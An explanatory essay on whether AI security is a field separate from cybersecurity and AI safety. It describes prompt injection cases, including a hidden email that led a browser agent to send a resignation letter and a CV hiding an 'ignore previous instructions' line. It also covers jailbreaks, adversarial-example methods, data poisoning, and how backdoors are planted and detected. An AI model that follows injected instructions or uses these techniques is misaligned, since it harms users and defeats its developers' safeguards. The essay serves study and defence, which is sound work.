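# AI security as a research field: how it differs from cybersecurity and from AI safety

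## What AI security means and the argument for a separate field

AI security is the protection of AI systems against people or programs that deliberately try to subvert, misuse, steal or disable them. It takes most of its vocabulary from cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks, software and data against attack, and it shares some of its problems with AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing harm. Some researchers argue that AI security should be its own research area because attackers can exploit weaknesses that come from how developers build AI systems, and neither established field deals with these weaknesses adequately. Others see it as a branch of cybersecurity, as a part of AI safety, or as work the two should do together. The dispute is harder to follow because "AI security" has several meanings, and a claim may be true for only some of them.

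### A hostile email

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes attacks on one of the company's own products. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, files or email. The agent views webpages, clicks and types inside the user's browser much as the user would. To find weaknesses, OpenAI built an automated attacker, a program that learns by trial, error and reward which inputs trick the agent.

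In one of its attacks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*, the attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the agent later scanned the inbox to draft an out-of-office reply, it found the email, followed the instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. This happened in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI then trained the agent against this type of attack, and Dataconomy (2025) reports that the updated agent flagged the email to the user instead of following the instructions.

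Security specialists use a small set of terms to analyze such a case. An asset is anything worth protecting. Here the assets include the mailbox and the user's authority, meaning the power to send a message that a chief executive will take as genuine. According to The Decoder, an agent in this position could also forward sensitive emails, transfer money, and edit or delete files in the cloud. The more a user lets the agent do, the more assets there are to protect.

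The adversary is whoever deliberately tries to make a system fail or serve their own ends. In OpenAI's test, the adversary was a program. Outside the laboratory, it could be anyone who knows the user's email address, and some people are already trying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* covers a campaign that the security company Barracuda described in October 2026, in which one message contained both a typical phishing lure for the human reader and hidden text for the AI assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how large the campaign was.

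A vulnerability is a weakness that an adversary could use, and it is exploitable if a realistic adversary can use it to gain something. In the Atlas case, the adversary only needs to send an email, without guessing a password or breaking into the mail server. This is enough because the agent receives both the user's request and the stranger's message as text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. Developers mark the boundaries with quotation marks, brackets, tags and line breaks. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) explains that an ordinary program reads such punctuation by strict rules, while a language model interprets it probabilistically. A label meaning "this is only an email" therefore makes the model more likely to treat the text as an email but doesn't guarantee that it will.

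Whether any of this is a serious problem depends on the threat model, which states what must be protected, from whom, and what the adversary can see and do. In the email case, the goal might be to protect the user's mailbox and their right to speak in their own name from a stranger who can send one message but cannot see the user's request or access OpenAI's computers. Changing any part of the threat model changes the task. For example, the adversary might instead be the user, or an employee with access to the training data. Calling a system "secure" therefore means little without specifying the adversary.

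Security has three classic goals. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody tampers with the system or its data, and availability means that the service keeps working. The resignation letter was a failure of integrity because the agent did what the adversary wanted instead of what the user had asked for. *EchoLeak* (2025) documents a similar failure of confidentiality in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works on a company's mail and documents. An outsider could make Copilot hand over sensitive data by sending an email, without the user clicking anything. The research group Aim Labs found the flaw, and a patch came out before the details became public. A malicious email could also harm availability by telling the agent to delete the user's files or by keeping it too busy to finish the job.

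For systems that generate text or images, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the American standards agency NIST, adds a further kind of violation to these. It uses the term "misuse enablement" for getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. This can be classed as a violation of integrity, but the fit is awkward, since the user may be getting exactly what they asked for while the secrets stay safe and the service keeps running.

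### Learned models and written code

A programmer who wants a mail program to block dangerous attachments writes a rule, such as "if the file ends in .exe, do not open it". If the rule has a gap, someone can find the faulty line, correct it and release a patch. Real software is more complicated, but people still wrote the rules it follows and can go back and change them.

Developers of a learned model write down much less. They write a program with a great many adjustable numbers in it, called weights, and a training procedure that changes those numbers until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. RAND, the American research organisation, describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In symbols, the model is a function f(x, w), where x is the input and w stands for all the weights together. Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with its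 desired output yᵢ, training looks for

w that minimises (1/n) · Σ error(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

or, in words, for the weights that make the average mistake on the examples as small as possible. What the model does with any new x then depends on w. Nobody wrote w.

A toy spam filter shows the consequence. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights, and sends a message to the junk folder if the total is above 2. Training on old mail has produced these weights: "prize" +2.0, "transfer" +1.5, "meeting" −1.0, "minutes" −1.0. A message with the words "prize" and "transfer" scores 3.5 and goes to the junk folder. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "minutes" at the bottom, perhaps in white letters on a white background, the score falls to 1.5 and the message reaches the inbox with the same lure for the human reader.

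The filter adds up the weights as its author intended, so the program has no coding mistake. The weights also fit the old mail well, since messages about meetings were mostly harmless. The author can retrain the filter on mail that includes the padded messages, but some other padding may work against the new weights. Spammers were using innocent words to get past filters by 2004. Advocates of a separate field call this kind of weakness an inherent vulnerability, meaning that it comes from how a system is built or trained rather than from a programming mistake that a patch could correct.

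A large language model's behaviour also comes from weights and training, but it has billions of weights instead of four and combines them in a far more complicated way. Its developers train it first to predict text and then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, which gives it a strong tendency to do as the user asks. But nobody can open the file of weights and point to the number that stands for "obey the user, ignore the email". The model is surrounded by plenty of written code that fetches the messages, opens the pages and sends the replies, and this code can have ordinary bugs with ordinary patches. The full AI system consists of the model and this code.

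### The types of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Vassilev and colleagues define its subject as attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems. Roughly, an adversary can attack the model in the formula above through the input x, the training examples, or the weights w.

Attacks through the input need no access to the developer's computers. An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The padded spam is a crude example, and Vassilev and colleagues mention better-known cases with images, such as stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. The attack in the Atlas case was prompt injection, in which an adversary plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues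 attribute prompt injection to combining untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

A jailbreak is an input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. It can read much like a prompt injection, but the user is attacking the developer's restrictions, whereas a user who receives an email with hidden instructions for the model is the victim. Usage varies. Adrien Merveille of the security company Check Point, interviewed in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, counts talking a chatbot out of its instructions as "direct" injection and hiding text in an email as "indirect". Below, "prompt injection" means only the hidden kind.

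Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The adversary tampers with the training data to change what the model learns. If the spammer can get a few thousand harmless messages containing the word "prize" into the filter's training set, the weight of "prize" will drop. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and poisoning is one way to install it. In the toy filter, the trigger could be a rare word that the adversary puts into many messages labelled "harmless", so that training gives it a weight of −5. Any spam containing the word then passes, and the backdoor is hard to notice because the filter treats all other mail as before. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the label the adversary chose.

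An adversary can copy or alter the file that holds a model's weights. They can also work out details of the model by sending it many queries and studying the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. Other attacks try to recover secrets inside the model, such as passages of its training data.

Any of these attacks can be adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Suppose a company screens incoming emails for the phrase "ignore your previous instructions". The screen may do very well against last year's attacks, but an adversary who knows about it will write something else. Testing it on last year's attacks therefore reveals little about how well it would stop that adversary.

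### Several things called "AI security"

In 2023 Joseph Thacker wrote in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* that "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI red teaming" (testing a system by attacking it) meant different things to different people, which made it hard to look up research or apply for the right job. He proposed using "AI security" as the umbrella term for everything, including AI alignment, which he summarized as "Prevent AI from killing us". Few people now use the term that broadly, but the confusion he described remains.

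Harriet Farlow (2026), in *Practical AI Security*, treats security mainly as protecting a system from external threats such as adversarial attacks, data poisoning or model theft. According to her publisher's page for the book, she has a doctorate in adversarial machine learning and runs Mileva Security Labs, an Australian AI security company. Pandagle (2026), in *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios*, adds that Farlow was acting technical director at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. In Farlow's experience as a practitioner, people use "AI security" for three different things: securing AI systems against outside threats, using AI to attack or defend other systems, and protecting the leading AI companies' models from theft by foreign states. This is her personal view, not a survey result, and her company sells services of the first kind.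 She is also uneasy about how much foreign states have come to dominate the discussion.

A separate literature covers how to protect AI companies. RAND calls a model's weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work, because whoever takes them benefits from the developer's spending on data, algorithms and computing power and can use the model as they like. A follow-up from RAND extends the concern to algorithmic insights, the know-how behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a screen left in view. Most of this applies to any firm with valuable secrets. Who steals a model matters a great deal, but the theft need not exploit anything specific to machine learning.

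In *AI Security*, a short post, the veteran computer security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) divides the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI, and urges researchers to know which one they are working on. He does not define these terms, but security of AI presumably covers attacks such as the hostile email, and perhaps the theft of weights. Security with AI would mean using AI for defence. Security from AI is the least clear of the three. It could mean protection against criminals who use AI, against AI systems that cause damage on their own, or both. On this reading, Schneier separates attack from defence, whereas Farlow's scheme groups them together, and he has no separate category for the companies.

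The broadest current definition of AI security comes from *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by staff of the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations. The definition covers the challenges, capabilities and practices that arise where cybersecurity and AI meet. The paper's examples are safeguarding model weights, evaluating whether models raise the risk of cyberattacks, developing standards, using AI to strengthen defensive tools, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. According to the paper, the term broadened once language models began to write code and act with some autonomy. Before that, a model was a small component that recognised images or spotted fraud, and most of the work was adversarial machine learning. The paper discloses that Irregular sells testing and auditing to AI companies and could profit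 if the agenda is widely adopted.

| Use of "AI security" | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI systems | The model, its data and the software around it, and the people who rely on them | Anyone who tries to manipulate, misuse, steal or disable the system |
| Using AI for defence | Ordinary networks, software and data | Attackers of every kind |
| Protection from attacks that use AI | Networks, institutions and people | Attackers equipped with AI and, on some readings, AI systems acting on their own |
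| Guarding AI companies | Weights, algorithmic insights and other secrets | Foreign intelligence services, competitors, disloyal staff |
| The whole overlap of AI and cybersecurity | All of the above | All of the above, including the AI agents a company runs itself |

From here on, "AI security" means securing AI systems, unless another sense is named. The boundary is somewhat blurry. Stealing a model by sending it carefully chosen queries is clearly an attack on an AI system, while stealing it by bribing an employee is an attack on a company, although the loss is the same. Farlow's book lists model theft among the threats to systems without distinguishing between these methods.

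The argument for a separate field rests on weaknesses that come with learning from data, so it applies to only some meanings of "AI security". Those weaknesses are unrelated to vetting staff or locking server rooms. If governments spend more on keeping model weights out of foreign hands, or security teams buy more AI tools to search for bugs, that work may be called AI security, but its growth does not strengthen the case for a new discipline.

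### The argument in five premises

Advocates of a separate field rarely set the argument out step by step. Put together from what they write, it has five premises.

1. The weaknesses of AI systems that matter here come from how those systems are built.
2. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses, and do.
3. Established cybersecurity methods do not suffice against them.
4. AI safety work does not suffice either.
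5. The problem has defences of its own.

The conclusion is that AI security should be a separate research area.

The claim about how systems are built has a modest version, which covers the models that companies now train with present methods, and an ambitious one, which covers any system that learns its behaviour from data. Vassilev and colleagues stay close to the modest version when they write that the statistical nature of machine learning allows attacks beyond those that traditional software faces. OpenAI goes further about one kind of attack. eWeek quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

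"Can exploit, and do" combines two claims that need different evidence. Tests such as OpenAI's provide evidence about what adversaries could achieve, but showing what they actually achieve requires evidence from incidents, including how much someone gained or lost.

AI companies still need passwords, access controls and monitoring, but the argument for a separate field is that these measures leave some problems unsolved. Practitioners often illustrate this with leaks of personal data. If a website leaks customer records through a flaw in its code, an engineer patches the code. When a language model can be made to reproduce records from its training data, the remedy may be to retrain it, change its standing instructions or accept the risk. Gekker and colleagues, who use their own, broader definition of AI security, write that it is "not simply an extension of traditional cybersecurity". In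 the same passage, they say the field should build on existing methods and develop new ones only where risks specific to AI require them.

The complaint about AI safety is that its researchers can overlook adversaries. A researcher who studies whether a model will do harm in normal use, or pursue goals its developer did not intend, may never ask what happens when an intelligent opponent spends a month looking for an input that makes it fail. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), written when the British government's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute, also notes that the word "security" often implies an adversary. Some security practitioners add that, in their experience, safety researchers have tended to dismiss attacks on today's products as a short-term problem, much less important than the dangers of far more capable systems.

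The argument needs the premise about defences because a hazard alone is not enough to make a research area. There must also be methods that people can propose, test and improve, and that they would not have developed anyway in another field. One candidate is OpenAI's retraining of the Atlas agent on attacks that OpenAI's own automated attacker had found. Another is any design that keeps the user's instructions separate from the text of a stranger's email, so that the agent can never treat the email as an order.

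People who reject the conclusion dispute different steps of the argument. Those who regard AI security as a branch of cybersecurity tend to say that cybersecurity's methods are sufficient, or will be once practitioners adapt them, as they did for the web and mobile phones. Those who place it within AI safety answer that preventing harm includes preventing harm caused by attackers. Those who favour joint work can accept that neither field is sufficient alone and still doubt that creating a third is the solution.

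## In what sense AI systems are inherently vulnerable

The argument for a separate field starts from the premise that the weaknesses of AI systems come from how developers build them. Advocates call these weaknesses "inherent", but people use the word for three claims of very different strength, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Unfixed, no known fix, unfixable

The weakest claim is that a vendor knows of a weakness but will not or cannot remove it, perhaps because the repair would cost too much or spoil the product. An unfixed weakness is not necessarily inherent. For example, a shop may run its website on insecure ten-year-old database software, but that doesn't show that databases are inherently insecure.

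A stronger claim is that a weakness has no known fix, meaning that researchers have looked for a complete fix without finding one. The evidence is a record of failed attempts, and a single success would overturn the claim. The strongest claim is that the weakness is unfixable, meaning that no complete fix can exist. Establishing this takes a proof, because no number of failed attempts is enough, and a proof applies only to systems that meet its assumptions.

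A fix also has to leave the system useful. The toy spam filter described earlier could stop all spam by sending every message to the junk folder, but then it would be useless. A complete fix has to stop every attack that the threat model allows, whereas a partial one makes attacks rarer or harder to carry out. A large reduction in failures is usually good enough against ordinary accidents, but an adversary who can easily try again will look for the attacks that still work.

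### Small changes that add up

Adversarial examples are the easiest of these weaknesses to quantify. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that they arise because neural networks, the learned models behind modern image and language systems, are too linear, meaning that they respond to small changes much as a weighted sum does. Some researchers had at first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones.

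Take a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, as the spam filter does:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The inputs might be the brightness values of an image. The adversary may change each of them by at most e, an amount too small for anyone to notice. Where the weight is positive, the adversary raises the input by e, and where it is negative, lowers the input by e. Either way the output goes up, and the total shift is

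shift = e · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and e is 0.01. The change to each input then adds 0.001 to the output, and together the changes add 1.0. If the model labels an image "cat" whenever the output is above zero, an image that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4 and is labeled "cat".

Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. Each input is equally likely to add or subtract 0.001, so most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is √1,000 × 0.001, or about 0.03. The adversary's total is larger by a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 32 here and would be 1,000 for an image with a million values.

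This is why a model can classify grainy photographs accurately and still fail against someone who knows in which direction to change the input. It is also why training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise, it still misclassified more than 86% of the adversarial examples.

A deep network is more than a single weighted sum, so the adversary uses slopes instead of weights. The slope for each input is how much the model's error would rise if that input increased slightly, and the software that trains the network can compute these slopes with little computation. The adversary then moves every input by e in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to change an image classifier's answer by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step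 that an ordinary digital image can record. They suggested that networks have this weakness because developers prefer ones that behave in a nearly linear way, which are easier to train.

The weakness cannbe removed from a plain weighted sum, because a linear model that gives different answers to different inputs must have nonzero weights, and the formula for the shift then applies. Goodfellow and colleagues did not extend this conclusion to deep networks. They pointed to a theorem that a large enough network with at least one hidden layer (a stage of calculation between input and output) can approximate any function as closely as one likes, including functions that resist small changes. It is difficult, however, to get a training procedure to find such a function.

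The paper reports some progress from training on adversarial examples, which cut one network's error rate on that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also describes tests of networks that respond only to inputs close to a remembered example. These networks had very low confidence in their answers when fooled, but they were poor at recognising anything new. The paper therefore supports the claim that there was no known fix, though it leaves open that better training methods might one day provide one.

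Researchers dispute the linear explanation. A common type of network consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges, so researchers can count the pieces between an ordinary image and its altered version. If the linear explanation were right, the two images should lie in the same piece or close to it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that many pieces lay between them, and that the adversary's direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The arithmetic above still holds for linear models, but it is probably an incomplete explanation for deep ones. Researchers agree that adversarial examples exist, but until they also agree on the cause, it is hard to argue that the problem cannot be fixed.

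### Poisoned training data and backdoors

A learned model's weights depend on its training examples, so anyone who can supply examples can influence the weights. Developers of language models train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. The practical risk depends on how much text an attacker would need to plant.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, this would be an unrealistic amount of text, which suggested that bigger models were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The paper was a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

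The team trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the clean text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a fixed trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. They trained 72 models in total, including repeated runs and some variation in the amount of clean text.

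At every model size, 250 documents were enough to work reliably, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The toy spam filter suggests one reason why clean data may offer so little protection. Messages without the trigger word don't change that word's weight, so training on a million more harmless ones wouldn't correct it. Language models are more complicated, and Souly and colleagues mention that larger models learn more from each example as another possible factor.

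The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to make a model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the number of clean ones, even when the clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

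These results concern simple backdoors in fairly small models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. It also says attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their documents into a training set, and much less by how many they could write.

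A developer that trained only on text it had checked thoroughly would be much safer from outside poisoning. The weakness is therefore partly one that companies could fix in principle but don't, because checking all the training text is impractical. Poisoning is harder to address in a model that has already been trained on unchecked data, or that a company has bought from a supplier it can't inspect.

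IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, began a programme called TrojAI in 2020 and ran it for several years to address this problem. Its researchers had to decide whether a finished model contained a backdoor, which they called a "trojan", and later also tried to remove it. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods of detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, but it needed much more computing power.

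Neither method provided a general solution. Techniques developed for image models often failed on language models, where a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as well as a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security challenge. They also call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved scientific problem, because defenders who have weakened a backdoor cannot be certain that nothing is left. They recommend more investment in this research, so they have some reason to stress what remains unsolved, but they are describing the limits of methods that their own programme funded.

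In one experiment in the report, researchers took 40 language models with known backdoors and built a simple statistical test, called a linear probe, on the numbers that each model computes internally while it processes a text. The probes scored 0.935 on average at telling activated backdoors from ordinary text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had built the probes from examples that contained the trigger. In another experiment, they used no knowledge of the trigger and broke a model's internal activity down into features that people could interpret, such as words about quantity or music. They could not conclude that any of these features corresponded to the backdoor. So even when a backdoor leaves a clear mark inside a model, a defender may have little chance of finding that mark without examples of the trigger.

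TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. A model may learn a shortcut from untampered data, such as treating a grassy background as evidence of a cow, and an adversary can exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. Checking the training data for malicious documents would not prevent this. Of the evidence on training data, natural trojans best fit the word "inherent" because they come from learning itself and need no attacker during training. Even so, they support only the claim that there is no known fix.

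### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites that many security specialists know how to stop. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, warns that the comparison is dangerous. Its author, David C, is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research.

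SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a website has a box where staff type a customer's surname, and the programmer has written code that pastes the surname into a command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

This tells the database to return the records of every customer called Smith. An attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a` into the box instead of a surname, and the command becomes:

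`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`

Since "a" always equals "a", the condition is true for every customer and the database returns all the records. The attacker's quotation mark ends the surname early, so the database treats the rest of the text as part of the command instead of as data.

The fix is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, `WHERE surname = ?`, and supplies the surname separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gap, so it treats the input only as a surname to look up. If an attacker types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the database looks for a customer with that surname and finds none. Filtering out suspicious surnames would only make an attack less likely to succeed, whereas a parameterised query prevents anything typed in the box from becoming part of the command.

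David C illustrates prompt injection with a recruitment system. A company instructs a language model to score each candidate's CV against its requirements, and supplies the CV as data. One candidate adds hidden text to the CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This resembles the surname attack, so a web developer might expect a similar fix.

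But a language model has no gap to fill. It receives the company's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. David C writes that the model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". Researchers have tried training models to give priority to the real instructions, marking which part of the text is data, and detecting attempted injections. In his view, all these methods try to add a distinction to a technology that doesn't have one. He therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection does.

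He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special authority that someone without that authority can trick into using it for them. The browser agent that sent a resignation letter because of a stranger's email was a confused deputy, because it had permission to send mail as the user and the stranger did not. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. This is difficult with a language model because the user's request and the stranger's are both part of the text from which it predicts the next token.

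David C forecasts that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, much as OpenAI says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. He makes a stronger claim when he calls models inherently confusable because "the risk can't be mitigated", which comes close to saying the problem is unfixable. His argument gives a good reason why there is no known fix and why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over, but it doesn't prove that no fix can exist.

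The argument that the problem is "unfixable" lacks a reason why a model could not learn the distinction perfectly. If the developer puts special marks that candidates can't type before and after each CV, a network could in principle compute a function that never follows instructions between the marks, just as a deep network can in principle resist small changes to an image. At present, developers can't guarantee that training will give a model this property, or confirm that the model has it by inspecting the weights. Database designers can guarantee and confirm the equivalent property because they wrote the rules that keep the surname out of the command.

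Even when a fix exists, people may not use it. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the exposed websites had protections in place. Better defaults made the problem rare only after about a decade of break-ins. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

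Two mathematical results come closer to showing that some weaknesses are unfixable. One concerns a model's behaviour under hostile prompts, and the other backdoors planted by a dishonest developer.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, define alignment as making a model's behaviour useful and harmless for its users. They prove, within their theoretical framework, that if a model has a nonzero probability of showing a behaviour, some prompts can bring it out, and the probability of the behaviour increases with the length of the prompt. Training that makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it is therefore not safe against an adversary who chooses the prompt.

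A simplified example shows why a longer prompt might help an adversary. Suppose a model's text comes from one of two characters, a polite one with probability 999 in 1,000 and a malicious one with probability 1 in 1,000. The adversary fills the prompt with sentences that the malicious character would be twice as likely to write, so each sentence doubles the odds that the malicious character is speaking. After ten sentences the odds are about even, and after fifteen they are about 33 to 1 in favour of the malicious character. If better training had cut the starting probability to one in a million, the adversary would need only about ten more sentences to reach the same odds. Only a starting probability of exactly zero would prevent this, and language models normally give every possible next token at least a tiny probability.

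The argument depends on the model weighing evidence in this orderly way, which a real model may not do. The main gap between the theorem and deployed systems is that someone has to show that a given model fits the framework. Wolf and colleagues point to jailbreaks of ChatGPT as a large-scale demonstration. The jailbreaks show that such prompts exist for some models, but the reason could be different from the one in the proof.

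A prompt can exist without an adversary being able to find it, and it may be too long for the product to accept. The theorem also doesn't cover the code around the model. A company could limit the length of messages or use a separate program to check the answers. Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out a complete fix that relies on making bad behaviour less likely, but it doesn't show that a system containing a language model can't be protected.

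The theorem about backdoors assumes a different threat model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a dishonest outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model that passes the bank's tests, but it keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable, meaning that no program running in a realistic amount of time could tell the model from one trained honestly.

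The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, as much of modern cryptography does. One construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The dishonest company adds a signature check that changes the model's answer when part of an application is a valid signature of the rest. The bank could send the model millions of test applications without finding one that sets off the backdoor, because finding one would require forging a signature. This construction works with any model, though someone who examined the model's inner workings might notice the added check.

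Another construction stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. The secret key is a pattern in those numbers, and finding it would require solving one of the hard problems. But the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random. Modern networks also start with random weights, but training then repeatedly adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden pattern would survive this, and they call the construction a proof of concept.

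So the theorem doesn't show that honestly trained models contain backdoors, or that anyone could hide one this perfectly in a large language model. It also covers only detection, and a defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe one way to do this by adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. If the backdoor depends on a very small change to the input, the noise drowns out that change. The defender has to know roughly how large the change can be, because an adversary who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

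An attacker who poisons training data has less control than the dishonest company, and a more recent paper, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), proves that this difference limits how far the theorem applies. In the paper's setting, the attacker influences the model only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, the training procedure has learned the rule. A defender who has as many labelled examples of the same kind can learn the rule too by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model to learn, so the backdoor does not work.

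Kaneko tested this on four language models using sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the secret rule depended on whether the number in a single position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models recognised new cases with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule mixed all 16 numbers with secret weights in a way that is very hard to learn. The attacker's models memorised much of their training data, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than chance on new sequences.

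However, the defender needs a representative set of triggers, which the TrojAI researchers found hard to get for language models. Kaneko acknowledges that his proof does not address this problem. When he used an existing trigger inversion method to supply the examples, the defence worked for triggers made of a few strings but usually failed when the trigger required ten strings at once. His paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. If the result holds up, cryptography does not rule out fixing the poisoning that outsiders can carry out through labels alone, and the remaining difficulty is practical.

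The evidence on adversarial examples, backdoors and prompt injection supports the middle claim, that there is no known complete fix for present methods. Neither impossibility theorem shows that today's AI systems are unfixable.

### Ordinary software, secure systems and new designs

Security engineers can object that ordinary software also always has flaws. Large programs ship with undiscovered bugs, and companies leave known bugs in place for years. If "inherent" only means that there will always be another flaw, an email program is as inherently vulnerable as a language model.

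This is a good objection to the claim that a weakness is unfixed, which is true of nearly every product. It is less persuasive against the claim that there is no known fix. In an ordinary program, a patch usually stops the attack for everyone who installs it, and sometimes a better tool removes a whole class of flaws, as parameterised queries did where programmers used them. But a developer who trains a model to ignore one hostile email can't tell which rewordings will still succeed, and David C notes that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since some flaws in ordinary software are so deep in the design that engineers can only work around them.

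Another objection is that a system can be secure even if one of its components is not. Companies already depend on staff, whom a clever caller can manipulate, and no fix prevents this completely. They manage the risk by limiting what each person can do alone. The same approach works for the browser agent. If it needed the user's approval to send a message, the hostile email might still fool the model, but the resignation letter would remain a draft. David C himself recommends safeguards like this that don't depend on the model behaving well.

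How much this helps depends on where the harm occurs. Ordinary code can block an action such as sending an email. In the recruitment example, however, the harm is an undeserved score, and the company wants the model to score the CV, so there is no dangerous tool to take away. A program can check that the score is a number between 1 and 10, but it can't check that the candidate deserves it. The dishonest loan model and the vision system that misreads a stop sign have the same problem. A vulnerable model makes the whole system vulnerable wherever the system relies on the model's judgement and has no independent way to check it. The premise that AI systems are inherently vulnerable is therefore easier to defend for models than for every system that contains one.

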